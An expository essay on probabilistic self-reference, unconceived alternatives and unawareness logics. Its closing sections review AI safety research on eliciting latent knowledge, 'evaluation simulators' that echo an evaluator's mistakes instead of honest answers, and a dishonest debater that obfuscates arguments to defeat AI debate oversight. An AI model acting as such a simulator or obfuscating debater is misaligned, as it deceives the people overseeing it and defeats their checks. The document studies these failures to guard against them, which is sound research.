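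We start with probabilities that obey the usual laws and assign 1 to everything a theory such as PA proves. We then add a symbol P to the language, and we want the agent's beliefs about P to match its actual probabilities. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why it is too strong to require that a probability lie between a and b exactly when the agent is certain that it does. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". If G's probability is less than 1, the agent must be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, so G's probability is 1. If G's probability is 1, the agent is certain that P(G) is less than 1, so G's probability must be less than 1 after all.

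Christiano and his colleagues therefore kept only one direction. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P( a < P('φ') < b ) = 1

The P outside the quotation is the agent's actual probability, and P('φ') is the term in its language that refers to that probability. So if the agent gives φ a probability of 70%, it is certain that this probability is between 69% and 71%, and even between 69.999% and 70.001%. But the agent need not be certain that the probability is exactly 70%.

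This small uncertainty is enough to deal with the paradoxes. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) is less than 30%". If the agent gave G a probability of 40%, it would be certain that P(G) was above 30%, and so certain that G was false. If it gave G 20%, it would be certain that G was true. Only a probability of exactly 30% works. The agent then knows that P(G) is extremely close to 30% but is unsure which side it falls on, and gives a 30% chance that it is slightly lower.

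Stricter rules can bring the contradiction back. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the rule that if a sentence has probability 1, then the statement that it has probability 1 must also have probability 1. Adding this rule to a quite minimal theory of probability makes the theory inconsistent. The principle of Christiano and his colleagues avoids the problem because an agent that is certain of φ need only be certain that P(φ) is above 99%, above 99.9% and so on, not that it equals 1.

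### Why the distribution exists

The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as Kosoy's forecaster and the betting market did. For any candidate distribution, we list all the true statements of the form "the probability of φ is between a and b". We then collect every distribution that is certain of everything on that list. There is always at least one, because the original theory doesn't restrict the new symbol, so we can interpret it as referring to the candidate. We need a candidate that belongs to its own collection, because it will then be certain of the right statements about itself.

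Each collection contains all mixtures of its members, and the collections change in a suitably continuous way with the candidate. Under these conditions, a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some candidate belongs to its own collection. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes how the same theorem proves that reflective oracles exist.

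No program can compute this distribution. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* points out that a program computing it would separate PA's theorems from its refutable sentences.

The aliens' box would solve this problem. The same post, which reports work with Sam Eisenstat, constructs a distribution of this kind that a program could compute if it had a device that solves the halting problem. The distribution assigns probabilities to statements about the very formula that defines it, so the language doesn't need a new symbol. But this formula is, by design, so hard to analyse that the original theory can prove almost nothing about how the distribution behaves, which makes the distribution less useful to an agent that wants to reason about itself.

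An agent with these probabilities also can't be certain that the principle holds for all of them. The walkthrough reports that giving that general statement a probability of 1 would lead to a contradiction. The later paper *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a stricter result, that the agent can't give any positive probability to its own coherence together with a version of the principle written inside its own language.

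A logical inductor gives up exact reflection but is computable. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of sentences, the nth of which is equivalent to "the market will price this sentence below 50 cents on day n", and prove that the nth sentence's price on day n converges to 50 cents as n grows.

### Trust in every claim

An agent with a symbol for its own probabilities can write a single sentence about everything Carol will ever say: "for every sentence X, I give less than a 1% chance that Carol claims X and X is false". This covers claims at every level of complexity, including claims about the agent's own probabilities. Tarski's theorem doesn't forbid this sentence because, for each X, it refers only to the agent's probability for one particular sentence, not to truth in general.

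But this sentence is about the agent's trust in Carol, and she could be wrong even if the sentence were true. It also allows a separate doubt about each of her claims, so an agent that accepted it might still be sure that she would eventually make a mistake, as Kosoy's forecaster can be.

The reflection principle also doesn't guarantee that the agent will believe the general sentence when it is true. For any particular X, the principle makes the agent certain that its doubt about that claim is below 1%, but the agent may not be certain, or even think it likely, that this holds for every X.

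## A scientific theory that nobody has thought of

An agent that can't work out what perfect honesty implies can still state the hypothesis, but it has no words for a scientific theory that nobody has thought of. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have often been in this position. They accept a theory after ruling out every rival they can think of, but in many historical cases the evidence also supported a very different theory that hadn't occurred to anyone. One of his examples is Charles Darwin, who believed that particles from every part of a parent's body collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the children. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because they share the same hereditary material. Stanford called these missing theories "unconceived alternatives" and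 concluded that today's scientists are probably overlooking some too.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, quote the physicist Pierre Duhem, who contrasted physics with geometry a century before Stanford. If two theorems of geometry contradict each other, disproving one proves the other. But disproving the hypothesis that light consists of particles wouldn't prove that it consists of waves, because light might be something else.

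Critics of Stanford reply that modern scientists search for alternatives much more thoroughly than Darwin's contemporaries did. Even so, it would be rash to be certain that no alternative is missing, but standard Bayesianism requires that certainty.

### A hypothesis that predicts nothing

A Bayesian's probabilities must add up to 100%. If an agent divides all 100% among the theories it can name, any other theory gets a probability of zero, like the aliens' box in Dai's story. In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories stated so far is true.

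Suppose the named theories together have a probability of 90% and the catch-all has 10%. The agent then observes something that had a probability of only 1% on every named theory. How much more should it now believe the catch-all? That depends on how probable the observation was if the catch-all is true:

| Probability of the evidence on the catch-all | Catch-all afterwards | Named theories afterwards |
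| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Nothing determines which row is correct. We normally work out how probable a theory makes the evidence from what the theory predicts, but the catch-all doesn't predict anything. Wenmackers and Romeijn define it as the set of all ways of assigning probabilities to the evidence, except those that known theories produce. These range from assignments that make the observation nearly certain to ones that make it nearly impossible. To average them, we would have to decide how much weight to give theories that nobody has formulated.

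The catch-all has no right answer to calculate, unlike the problem with the digits of pi, where one exists but the agent can't calculate it.

If we treat every possible result as equally likely when the catch-all is true, the catch-all's final probability depends on how we divide up the results. Suppose an instrument that shows whole numbers from 1 to 100 reads 37. If each number counts as a separate result, that reading has a probability of 1% under the catch-all. But we could also divide the results into "below 37", "exactly 37" and "above 37", and give each a probability of one third. The probability of the catch-all itself would then rise to about 79%. Neither division is obviously better than the other.

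Solomonoff's mixture would provide definite weights. Wenmackers and Romeijn mention that we could restrict the catch-all to computable ways of assigning probabilities, which is the idea behind Solomonoff's theory. But a bounded agent can't run the mixture, and an agent that could run it would already have every computable theory among its hypotheses, so it would hardly need a catch-all.

### Shaving theories off

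In 1992, the philosopher of science John Earman discussed a way to give probability to a new theory, which he called "shaving off". The catch-all is probability reserved for theories nobody has thought of, and each new theory gets a share of it. If the catch-all has 10% and a new theory gets 4%, the catch-all keeps 6%, and the older theories still have their 90%.

Earman himself wasn't satisfied with this, partly because later theories would get less and less probability. Suppose each new theory takes half of what remains. The first gets 5%, the second 2.5%, and the tenth less than 0.01%. If scientists had thought of the tenth theory first, it would have started with a probability about 500 times as high, even though its content is the same.

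His other worry was that shaving off doesn't describe scientific revolutions. A radically new theory may change which possibilities scientists can consider, rather than occupying a region they had already marked "none of the above".

### The food inspector

Wenmackers and Romeijn developed a version of shaving off that they call open-minded Bayesianism. They illustrate it with a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against food poisoning. If it does, each dish has a 1% chance of containing salmonella. If it doesn't, the chance is 20%. She orders five dishes and tests them with strips that she assumes are perfectly reliable. All five tests are positive.

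Five positive tests have a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen takes precautions, and 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, if it doesn't. If she started out thinking a careful and a careless kitchen equally likely, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But five positives were very unlikely even for a careless kitchen, so she begins to wonder whether the test strips were contaminated, which would have made all five tests positive for certain.

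A low probability isn't enough to show that a theory is missing. Any particular sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million. But in the inspector's case, other results would have been much easier to explain. For example, a careful kitchen would have had a 95% probability of five negative tests. Wenmackers and Romeijn treat the decision to look for a new hypothesis as outside their theory, though they think statistical measures of how well the current hypotheses predict might help with it.

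To see how their theory works, let τ be the starting probability of the catch-all, and x the probability it gives to the evidence. Both are unknown. Let pᵢ be the starting probability of a named hypothesis Hᵢ, assuming that one of the named hypotheses is true, and Lᵢ the probability it gives to the evidence. After the evidence,

P(Hᵢ | E) = (1 − τ) pᵢLᵢ / [ (1 − τ)(p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …) + τx ]

The agent can't calculate this number. But the denominator and the factor 1 − τ are the same for every named hypothesis, so they cancel when we compare two of them:

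P(Hᵢ | E) / P(Hⱼ | E) = pᵢLᵢ / pⱼLⱼ

The inspector can therefore say that the kitchen is 3.2 million times as likely to be careless as careful without knowing anything about the catch-all hypothesis.

When she thinks of the contaminated strips, she gives the new hypothesis part of the catch-all's starting probability, as if she had thought of it before the tests. She then calculates how probable it made the five positives, and rescales the older hypotheses so that the odds between them stay the same. If she gives all three hypotheses equal starting probabilities, the results are as follows, assuming that the truth is among the hypotheses she has named:

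| Hypothesis | Probability of five positives | Afterwards, with two hypotheses | Afterwards, with three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The kitchen takes precautions | 0.00000001% | 0.00003% | 0.00000001% |
| The kitchen is careless | 0.032% | 99.99997% | 0.03% |
| The strips were contaminated | 100% | Not yet considered | 99.97% |

The probability that the kitchen is careless falls from near certainty to 0.03% without any new test, but it is still 3.2 million times the probability that the kitchen is careful.

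The conclusion depends on the starting probabilities, which the theory does not determine. If the inspector thinks that one box of strips in 1,000 is contaminated, contaminated strips are still about six times as likely an explanation as a careless kitchen. If she thinks it is one in 10,000, a careless kitchen is the more likely explanation. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that she base these probabilities on facts about how often such things happen.

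### Evidence that everyone already had

The example also concerns the problem of old evidence. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that scientists often support a new theory with facts they already knew. Einstein, for instance, used general relativity to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. But a Bayesian who is already certain of a fact can't learn anything by conditioning on it.

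Daniel Garber proposed that in such a case the scientist learns that the theory implies the old fact. This is a discovery about logic, so his proposal requires giving up logical omniscience. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic, but they observe that such approaches assume the new theory was already among the sentences the scientist gave probabilities to. They want to explain how it gets there. Their inspector can use the old tests because she gives the new hypothesis a pre-test probability, then updates it on all five results.

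They also answer Earman's worry about shrinking probabilities. Since the catch-all never has a definite probability, we can imagine that probability as extremely close to 100%, so it can't run out. The older theories would then have tiny absolute probabilities, but we could still compare them with each other.

The drawback is that the agent no longer has absolute probabilities for its theories. The inspector knows that contaminated strips are over 3,000 times as likely as a careless kitchen, but she can't say how likely contaminated strips are, because some third explanation might be better than both. She wouldn't know how much to pay for a ticket worth $1 if the strips were contaminated. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their model therefore concerns only conditional belief. They point out that a standard Bayesian avoids the problem only by being certain that one of the named theories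 is true.

### A theory for every set of data

If the true hypothesis is among those an ordinary Bayesian considers, the Bayesian's predictions are guaranteed to eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide show in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal doesn't preserve this guarantee.

The danger is an endless supply of false theories made to fit the data. Suppose an agent is watching a fair coin and has "the coin is fair" among its hypotheses. After 20 tosses, someone proposes a theory that implies exactly those 20 results. It gives the data a probability of 1, while the fair coin gives them about one in a million. Unless the theory starts with a probability below about one in a million, the agent will prefer it to the truth. The theory will probably fail within a few tosses, but by then someone can have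 proposed another that fits all the results so far. The agent could keep making bad predictions forever, even though it had the right hypothesis from the beginning.

To prevent this, Sterkenburg and de Heide limit the starting probabilities of new theories and stop the old evidence from counting in their favour. They have each new theory assign the same probabilities as the agent did to everything that happened before someone proposed the theory. A new theory can then gain support only by predicting what happens next.

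This restores a version of the guarantee but removes the appeal of the inspector's reasoning, because her five positive tests would no longer support the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated. She would have to test more dishes, and each further positive would make contaminated strips five times as likely relative to a careless kitchen. That seems too strict for her, since she didn't invent the hypothesis by copying the results into it. But it may be hard to write a general rule that distinguishes her idea from a theory made to fit the results.

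### Should the old odds survive?

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø published a theory they called reverse Bayesianism. Its central rule is that when people discover new possibilities, the odds between the old ones stay the same. Suppose theories A and B have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and someone then thinks of C and gives it 50%. A falls to 30% and B to 20%, so A is still one and a half times as likely as B. If an experiment later refutes C, ordinary Bayesian updating restores the original 60% and 40%, so discovering C has the reverse effect of learning that it is false.

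Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be relevant to the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner entering your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you suspect an affair. Someone then suggests that the two of them might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You now have an innocent explanation for the visit, so it seems reasonable to become less confident that they are having an affair, relative to their being just good friends. The rule doesn't allow the odds between these two possibilities to change.

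One could reply that you had misjudged the evidence. You thought that a secret visit was very unlikely between people who were just good friends, and the party shows that it wasn't. You could then keep the odds from before the visit and correct only the probability of the visit. But then discovering a possibility can change what an old hypothesis predicts, whereas Wenmackers and Romeijn's formula keeps Lᵢ fixed for each old hypothesis.

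Anna Mahtani argues that the rule can contradict itself. In her example, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. Suppose you give Bob and the landlord a probability of 50% each. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of 50%. It then occurs to you that the flat might have another tenant. If you give this person 20% and keep the odds between Bob and the landlord even, Bob and the landlord get 40% each. But "a tenant is singing" then has a probability of 60%, so its odds against the landlord have changed from even to three to two. You can keep both sets of odds only if the new possibility gets a probability of zero.

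We could restrict the rule to the most basic possibilities, so that it covered "Bob is singing" but not "a tenant is singing". But before you thought of another tenant, these two descriptions covered the same case, and you had no reason to treat one as more basic. Wenmackers and Romeijn seem to avoid this problem because they identify each hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to the evidence, not by a description in words. They admit that they haven't dealt with discoveries that change what counts as a possible observation.

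### What Watson doesn't notice

These methods all start after someone has thought of the new theory. Economists and logicians have also tried to describe what people know before they have thought of a possibility. Economists have a practical interest in this because people can't write contracts about events they don't foresee. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini mention the economist Oliver Hart, who had a house built and didn't foresee that city regulations might prevent him from putting the driveway where he wanted it (*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, 1998).

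The usual model of knowledge starts with a list of all possible states of the world. An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which it is raining. An agent knows that an event has occurred if it occurs in every state the agent considers possible.

Several economists had hoped that this model could also represent unawareness. Dekel and colleagues illustrate the idea with Sherlock Holmes's assistant, Dr Watson. There are three states:

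- In state *a*, a person breaks into the house. The dog barks, and Watson knows that there is a human intruder.
- In state *b*, a dog breaks in. The cat howls, and Watson knows that there is a canine intruder.
- In state *c*, nobody breaks in, and both animals are quiet. Holmes would infer that there is no intruder, but Watson doesn't notice the silence and still considers all three states possible.

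In state *c*, Watson doesn't know that there is a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he can't rule out state *a*, where he would know. This looks like unawareness, because a person who is merely unsure about something can usually tell that they are unsure.

But the model also implies that Watson is aware that he is unaware of a human intruder, which is absurd because he must then have thought of one. By this test, Watson is unaware of a human intruder only in state *c*, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "the state is *c*" are the same event. He is aware of that event because he never knows that the state is *c* and always knows that he doesn't.

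### The theorem

Dekel and colleagues propose three axioms that any sensible account of unawareness should satisfy:

1. Plausibility. If an agent is unaware of an event, it doesn't know that the event has occurred, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know.
2. KU introspection. An agent never knows, of a particular event, that it is unaware of that event.
3. AU introspection. If an agent is unaware of an event, it is also unaware of being unaware of it.

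"Unaware" here means that the possibility hasn't occurred to the agent. A doctor in the 1940s, for example, was unaware of AIDS. If somebody had asked her about it, she would have become aware of it and known that she didn't know what it was.

They prove that if an agent satisfies these axioms and knows all tautologies, it is never unaware of anything. A tautology is a statement that is true in every state, such as "either it is raining or it isn't". The short proof begins by supposing that the agent is unaware of some event E.

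1. By AU introspection, the agent is unaware of the event "I am unaware of E".
2. By plausibility, it doesn't know that it doesn't know this event.
3. By KU introspection, the agent never knows that it is unaware of E. So "I don't know that I am unaware of E" is true in every state, which makes it a tautology.
4. The agent therefore fails to know a tautology, contrary to our assumption.

Dropping the assumption that an agent knows all tautologies doesn't help much. If we instead assume that an agent that knows one event also knows every event implied by the first, then an agent that is unaware of even one event knows nothing.

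Dekel and colleagues also consider the much weaker assumption that an agent aware of a proposition knows the obvious tautologies about it. Someone who has thought of rain should know that if it is raining, then it is raining. Even under this assumption, an agent that is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

The theorem depends on two features of the standard model. First, the model identifies a proposition with the set of states in which it is true. Every tautology is true in every state, so an agent that knows one tautology knows them all, even those that mention things it has never thought of. This is closely related to the logical omniscience that made it impossible to be unsure about a digit of pi.

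The other feature is that every state is a real possibility, in which each proposition is either true or false. Dekel and colleagues suggest dropping this feature. The economist's description of the world can mention the city's driveway regulations, but in the states the homeowner imagines, "the regulations forbid my driveway" should be neither true nor false. They give a small example in which this avoids the theorem. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) develop a general model for several people, with a separate set of states for each vocabulary, so that a person with a poorer vocabulary imagines less detailed states.

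Fritz and Lederman defend the standard model in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016), arguing that the theorem doesn't prove what people have taken it to prove. They distinguish three notions of awareness and claim that the standard model may fail for one of them but can represent the other two quite simply.

### "There is something I haven't thought of"

The second axiom prevents Watson from knowing that he is unaware of a human intruder in particular, but Dekel and colleagues see nothing wrong with his knowing that there is *something* he is unaware of.

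Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, construct a logic in which agents can have this more general belief. In their example, a doctor sends a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of things that he himself is not, and that some of these could help the patient. He can't say what they are, because if he could, he would be aware of them.

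Their logic extends an earlier one by Ronald Fagin and Halpern, in which each agent has a list of sentences that it is aware of. An agent explicitly knows a sentence if the sentence is on its list and is true in every state the agent considers possible. Halpern and Rêgo add variables that stand for sentences, which makes it possible to write

X(∃x ¬A(x))

X stands for "the agent explicitly knows that", and A(x) for "the agent is aware of x". So the formula means that the agent knows there is some sentence of which it is unaware. This is different from

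∃x X(¬A(x))

which means that there is some particular sentence of which the agent knows it is unaware. To know that, the agent would need to have a sentence mentioning x on its list, and so would normally be aware of x already. The first formula can be true when the second is false, as we can know that somebody will win a lottery without there being anyone we know will win.

They apply this to an investor and a broker who both know that the stock market is likely to rise tomorrow. The broker also knows that Amazon is about to announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor hasn't thought of this, but he can still form the sentence "the broker is aware of something that I'm not", and he knows it is true. That may be a good enough reason to let the broker manage his money.

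The variables stand only for sentences that don't contain such variables. Without this restriction, evaluating "every sentence is true" would require checking every sentence, including that one, so the definition of truth would be circular. Even with the restriction, a program can list all the formulas that are true in every model, but no program can decide for every formula whether it is one of them. So an agent that can suspect its own unawareness may not be able to work out everything that follows from that suspicion.

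### Not being sure that something is missing

In this first logic, an agent can't be *unsure* whether it is aware of everything. Halpern and Rêgo assume that agents know what they are aware of, so an agent's list is the same in every state it considers possible. The language is also the same in every state. The list therefore covers the whole language either in all the states the agent considers possible or in none of them, and the agent knows which.

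A scientist ought to be able to think that physics is probably incomplete without being certain. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009), Halpern and Rêgo allow different states to have different languages. Suppose an agent is aware only of the proposition p and considers two states possible. In one, the language contains only p, so there is nothing else to be aware of. In the other, the language also contains q. The agent then considers it possible that it is aware of everything and possible that it isn't.

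Halpern and Rêgo argue that an agent unaware of q can still consider a state whose language contains q, because q is only a label for something the agent doesn't understand. Replacing q with another unused label wouldn't change the agent's beliefs.

The labels can still carry some information. An agent can believe that there are at least two things it is unaware of, or that the specialist knows a fact that the agent is unaware of. The doctor can therefore believe that there is an effective treatment he has never heard of. Halpern and Rêgo didn't include probabilities in their logics. They expected that adding probabilities wouldn't be difficult, but said they hadn't checked the details.

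### Nothing to approximate

If probabilities were added, an agent could assign a 10% probability to "there is a true theory that I haven't thought of". It would then explicitly suspect that something was missing, much as Demski wanted an agent to suspect perfect honesty, but it would have no particular theory to approximate.

When Alice suspects that Carol is perfectly honest, she can run her model of Carol further and learn more with each step about what her hypothesis implies. A physicist who suspects that there is an unknown theory can't work out any of its predictions, however powerful her computer is. Extra computing power might help her invent a theory, but she would then be testing that theory, and she couldn't tell from her suspicion whether the theory was the right one.

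The logic of Halpern and Rêgo can also describe an agent like Alice, because the list of sentences an agent is aware of could contain just those it can evaluate in a given amount of time. They mention chess, where players know all the rules but are unaware, in this sense, of many consequences of their moves. When an opponent is short of time, experts choose positions that are hard to analyse. In their later paper, Halpern and Rêgo caution that some of their axioms don't suit this kind of unawareness. For example, they assume that an agent is aware of every sentence it can build from words it understands, but a bounded agent can't be aware of them all if awareness requires computation.

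A suspicion without content can still affect what an agent does. The inspector can put off closing the restaurant and buy a new box of strips, and the homeowner can set some money aside for surprises. The doctor can do better because he knows a specialist who is aware of what he is missing. If he believes whatever she recommends will be right, his belief covers treatments he has no words for. When she names one, he can act on her advice even if he doesn't understand it.

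There may also be many stages between complete unawareness and a theory that someone can state. An agent may learn that the missing proposition is true, that it concerns a particular disease, or that it explains a particular result. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that an agent may eventually have enough partial information about something to describe and discuss it, even though its language has no word for it. People then invent a name and add it to the language. Halpern and Rêgo leave how languages change in this way to further research.

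## A trained AI model that has learned a substitute for honesty

Demski called it "potentially concerning for alignment" that a reasoner might act roughly as if a speaker were honest without being able to conceive of perfect honesty, but he didn't explain why. The reasoners in his examples follow rules that somebody wrote down. Today's AI models learn to reason through training, and nobody gives them a list of hypotheses to consider. We can reconstruct his remark as a worry about such models in at least two ways, though he may have had something else in mind.

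A model might learn a limited substitute for the belief its developers intended, which could match that belief on every training question but differ on later ones. Suppose developers trained Alice only on questions that Carol would answer within 1,000 steps. Alice would get the same score whether she had learned that Carol is always right or only that Carol is right when she answers within 1,000 steps, so the developers couldn't tell which.

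An AI model might also be unable to recognise that its belief is a substitute. Alice, for example, saw no reason to run her model of Carol for another 500 steps. An AI model in this position couldn't improve its substitute or warn anyone about it, so its developers would have to find the problem themselves.

### What a model believes and what a checker would say

The worry about a hidden substitute closely resembles the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. Developers train a model to answer questions and want it to report what it believes, but it could instead learn to predict what a human would say. The two strategies give the same answers wherever humans can check, but may differ elsewhere.

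*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem using networks of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. One network represents the world as it is, and another represents it as the agent believes it to be. A variable is *latent* for anyone who can't observe it directly. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's real value, and *honest* if it gives the value the agent considers most probable given what it has observed.

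Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on his linesmen to tell him whether a player was offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. If they make a mistake and he repeats it, his decision is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but he believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. He is honest too, and his mistake comes from a bad model of the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information has neither problem, so its honest answers are always true.

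It is therefore tempting to train for honesty by rewarding true answers. But developers can reward only the answers that they judge to be true. Suppose a model learns to label pieces of code as correct or incorrect by imitating a human engineer. The engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples but would miss certain subtle bugs elsewhere. If the model can detect those bugs, it could learn either of two strategies:

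| Code | Engineer's label | Honest model | Model that predicts the engineer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bug | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Subtle bug, absent from training | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

Both strategies earn a perfect score in training. Friedl and colleagues call a model that predicts the engineer an *evaluation simulator*. They consider training methods that don't distinguish between agents that perform perfectly in training. They prove that such a method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if the evaluator would make mistakes in even one kind of situation outside training.

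The problem is worse when the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of memory error, and some of the training code contains it. A model that honestly labels this code "incorrect" loses reward. Every agent that performs perfectly must therefore say what the engineer would say, and Friedl and colleagues prove that all such agents are dishonest.

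If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the impossibility theorem shows only that perfect scores can't rule out a simulator. It doesn't give the probability of getting one, and it doesn't apply if developers have another reason to prefer one model, such as evidence about what happens inside it.

### Which strategy is simpler?

The probability of getting a simulator depends on what training favours among models with the same score. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, compares two such models in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post that came out of work with Christiano. Both models start from the same description of the world and make the same deductions from it. They differ only in the last step:

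- The honest model translates the question into its internal language, finds the answer among its deductions, and translates the answer back.
- The mimic looks through its deductions for one of the form "the human answers A to question Q", and outputs A.

If both models fit all the training data, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, however much data there is. The honest model needs a translation between its internal language and ordinary language, which the mimic doesn't need because it can treat the question as a string of characters. If this translation takes 40 more bits to specify, a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit favours the mimic by about a trillion to one.

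Hubinger thinks the real difference could be much smaller. A good description of the world has to include humans, and therefore a lot about how they use language, which the honest model might be able to reuse. This wouldn't help much if the description represented humans only as networks of neurons, because it would be hard to extract a translation from them. Reuse could also go wrong if the description included people's mistakes, because the simplest way to reuse it might copy the mistakes too. The "honest" model would then give the same answers as the mimic.

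Christiano proposed a way to improve the honest model's odds. We leave a gap in the description of the world where the human should be, and fill it only in ways that make the honest answer and the mimic's answer agree. This forces the human in the description to use language properly. The prior would then no longer count the information about language twice, so the honest model could include it with almost no extra penalty.

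A later version of the proposal checks for agreement on every possible question except those the human couldn't be expected to understand. Hubinger points out that filling the gap with a human who understands nothing would meet this requirement, since every question would then be an exception. He calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it close to fatal for the approach. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify a realistic human and 100 to specify one who understands nothing. Both meet the requirement, so the realistic human gets at most 2^−900 of the remaining weight and still takes at least 900 bits to specify. The requirement has saved at most 100 bits, which may be fewer than the translation needs.

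These calculations assume that training picks roughly the most probable model under a prior that favours simplicity. That may not be a good description of how neural networks learn, so the calculations can't establish which of the two models a developer would get.

### How similar is this to Alice's problem?

Alice's time-limited condition and the evaluation simulator can both pass every test in training, but they fail differently. Beyond her time limit, Alice has no opinion and guesses. The simulator can give a confident answer that is wrong whenever the evaluator would be wrong. A developer who asked for probabilities might notice Alice's doubt but would get no such warning from the simulator.

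The simulator can also conceive of the truth. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model of the world has the same variables as the real world. The simulator therefore has both a belief about whether the code is correct and a prediction of the engineer's label, and it could work out where the two differ. It doesn't report the difference because training never rewarded it for doing so. Eliciting latent knowledge thus supports the worry that developers may not notice a substitute, but not the worry that the model itself can't recognise it.

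A model would be unable to recognise its substitute only if it lacked the relevant variable altogether. Friedl and colleagues leave this case for future work, and they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that corresponds to nothing in your model of the world. They also assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model, which excludes logical uncertainty. For example, Alice might have a perfect model of Carol but not enough time to run it. Under their definition, her honest answer is the one her model implies, but she can't find out what that is.

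### Debating claims that nobody can check

Even a model with the right answer may have to defend it to someone who can't check it. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. The defender breaks its argument into parts, the opponent picks a doubtful part, and the defender breaks that part down further, until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

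A dishonest defender can exploit this procedure by breaking an easy question into hard ones. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime, although both debaters can run a quick test that shows it isn't. The defender divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but if the number is the product of two large primes, nobody knows a fast way to find out which. The opponent has to pick a range, and if it picks the wrong one, the false claim survives.

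*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the opponent an easier job. The defender, now called the prover, still breaks the argument into parts, but the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks one part to continue with and must say whether the opponent's estimate for it is too high or too low.

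For simplicity, suppose exactly one range contains a factor. The estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing it. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a range without one. The estimate for that range is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover divides this range into ten, the next estimate may be off by only one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the errors it finds, so it earns very little from an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

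In every round but the last, the prover earns its reward by predicting the direction of an inconsistency between the estimator's old probability for a claim and the new probabilities for the claim's parts. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the new probabilities. The possible reward grows each round so that an honest prover can recover earlier losses when the estimator's errors are revealed.

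An honest prover can secure a minimum reward against any estimator, however powerful, if it meets two conditions. It must be able to answer every part of its own argument correctly, and the argument must be *stable*. Suppose each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

For example, suppose a prover claims that most of 12 studies support a drug, and 8 of them do. The claim fails if two of the 8 are flawed, since 6 out of 12 is not a majority. If someone overturns two of the 8 at random, each has a 25% chance of being overturned, and the claim always fails. This is the worst case, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps is much less stable. If one random step is wrong, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the proof always fails, so ρ is 1,000.

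For an argument d levels deep, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). They also prove that, for any prover that gives the right answer to a fraction c of the questions, some estimator can hold its average reward to

c/ρ^(d+1) + η

The estimator can make η arbitrarily small by using more computation, and it doesn't need much more computation than the prover does. This second result doesn't require stable arguments, so an estimator can defend itself even against a prover that makes its argument impossible to check.

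With five levels and ρ = 4, the honest prover's minimum is 1/4,096, but developers would need only about 4⁵ debates (roughly 1,000) to get a useful training signal. In the older form of debate, with 12 parts at each level and an opponent that picks parts at random, they would need about 12⁵ (roughly 250,000).

Like a logical inductor, the estimator cannot determine the truth of most of the claims it gives probabilities to. But its probabilities only have to withstand one particular prover, on average over the questions, whereas a logical inductor's prices have to withstand every efficient trader in the long run.

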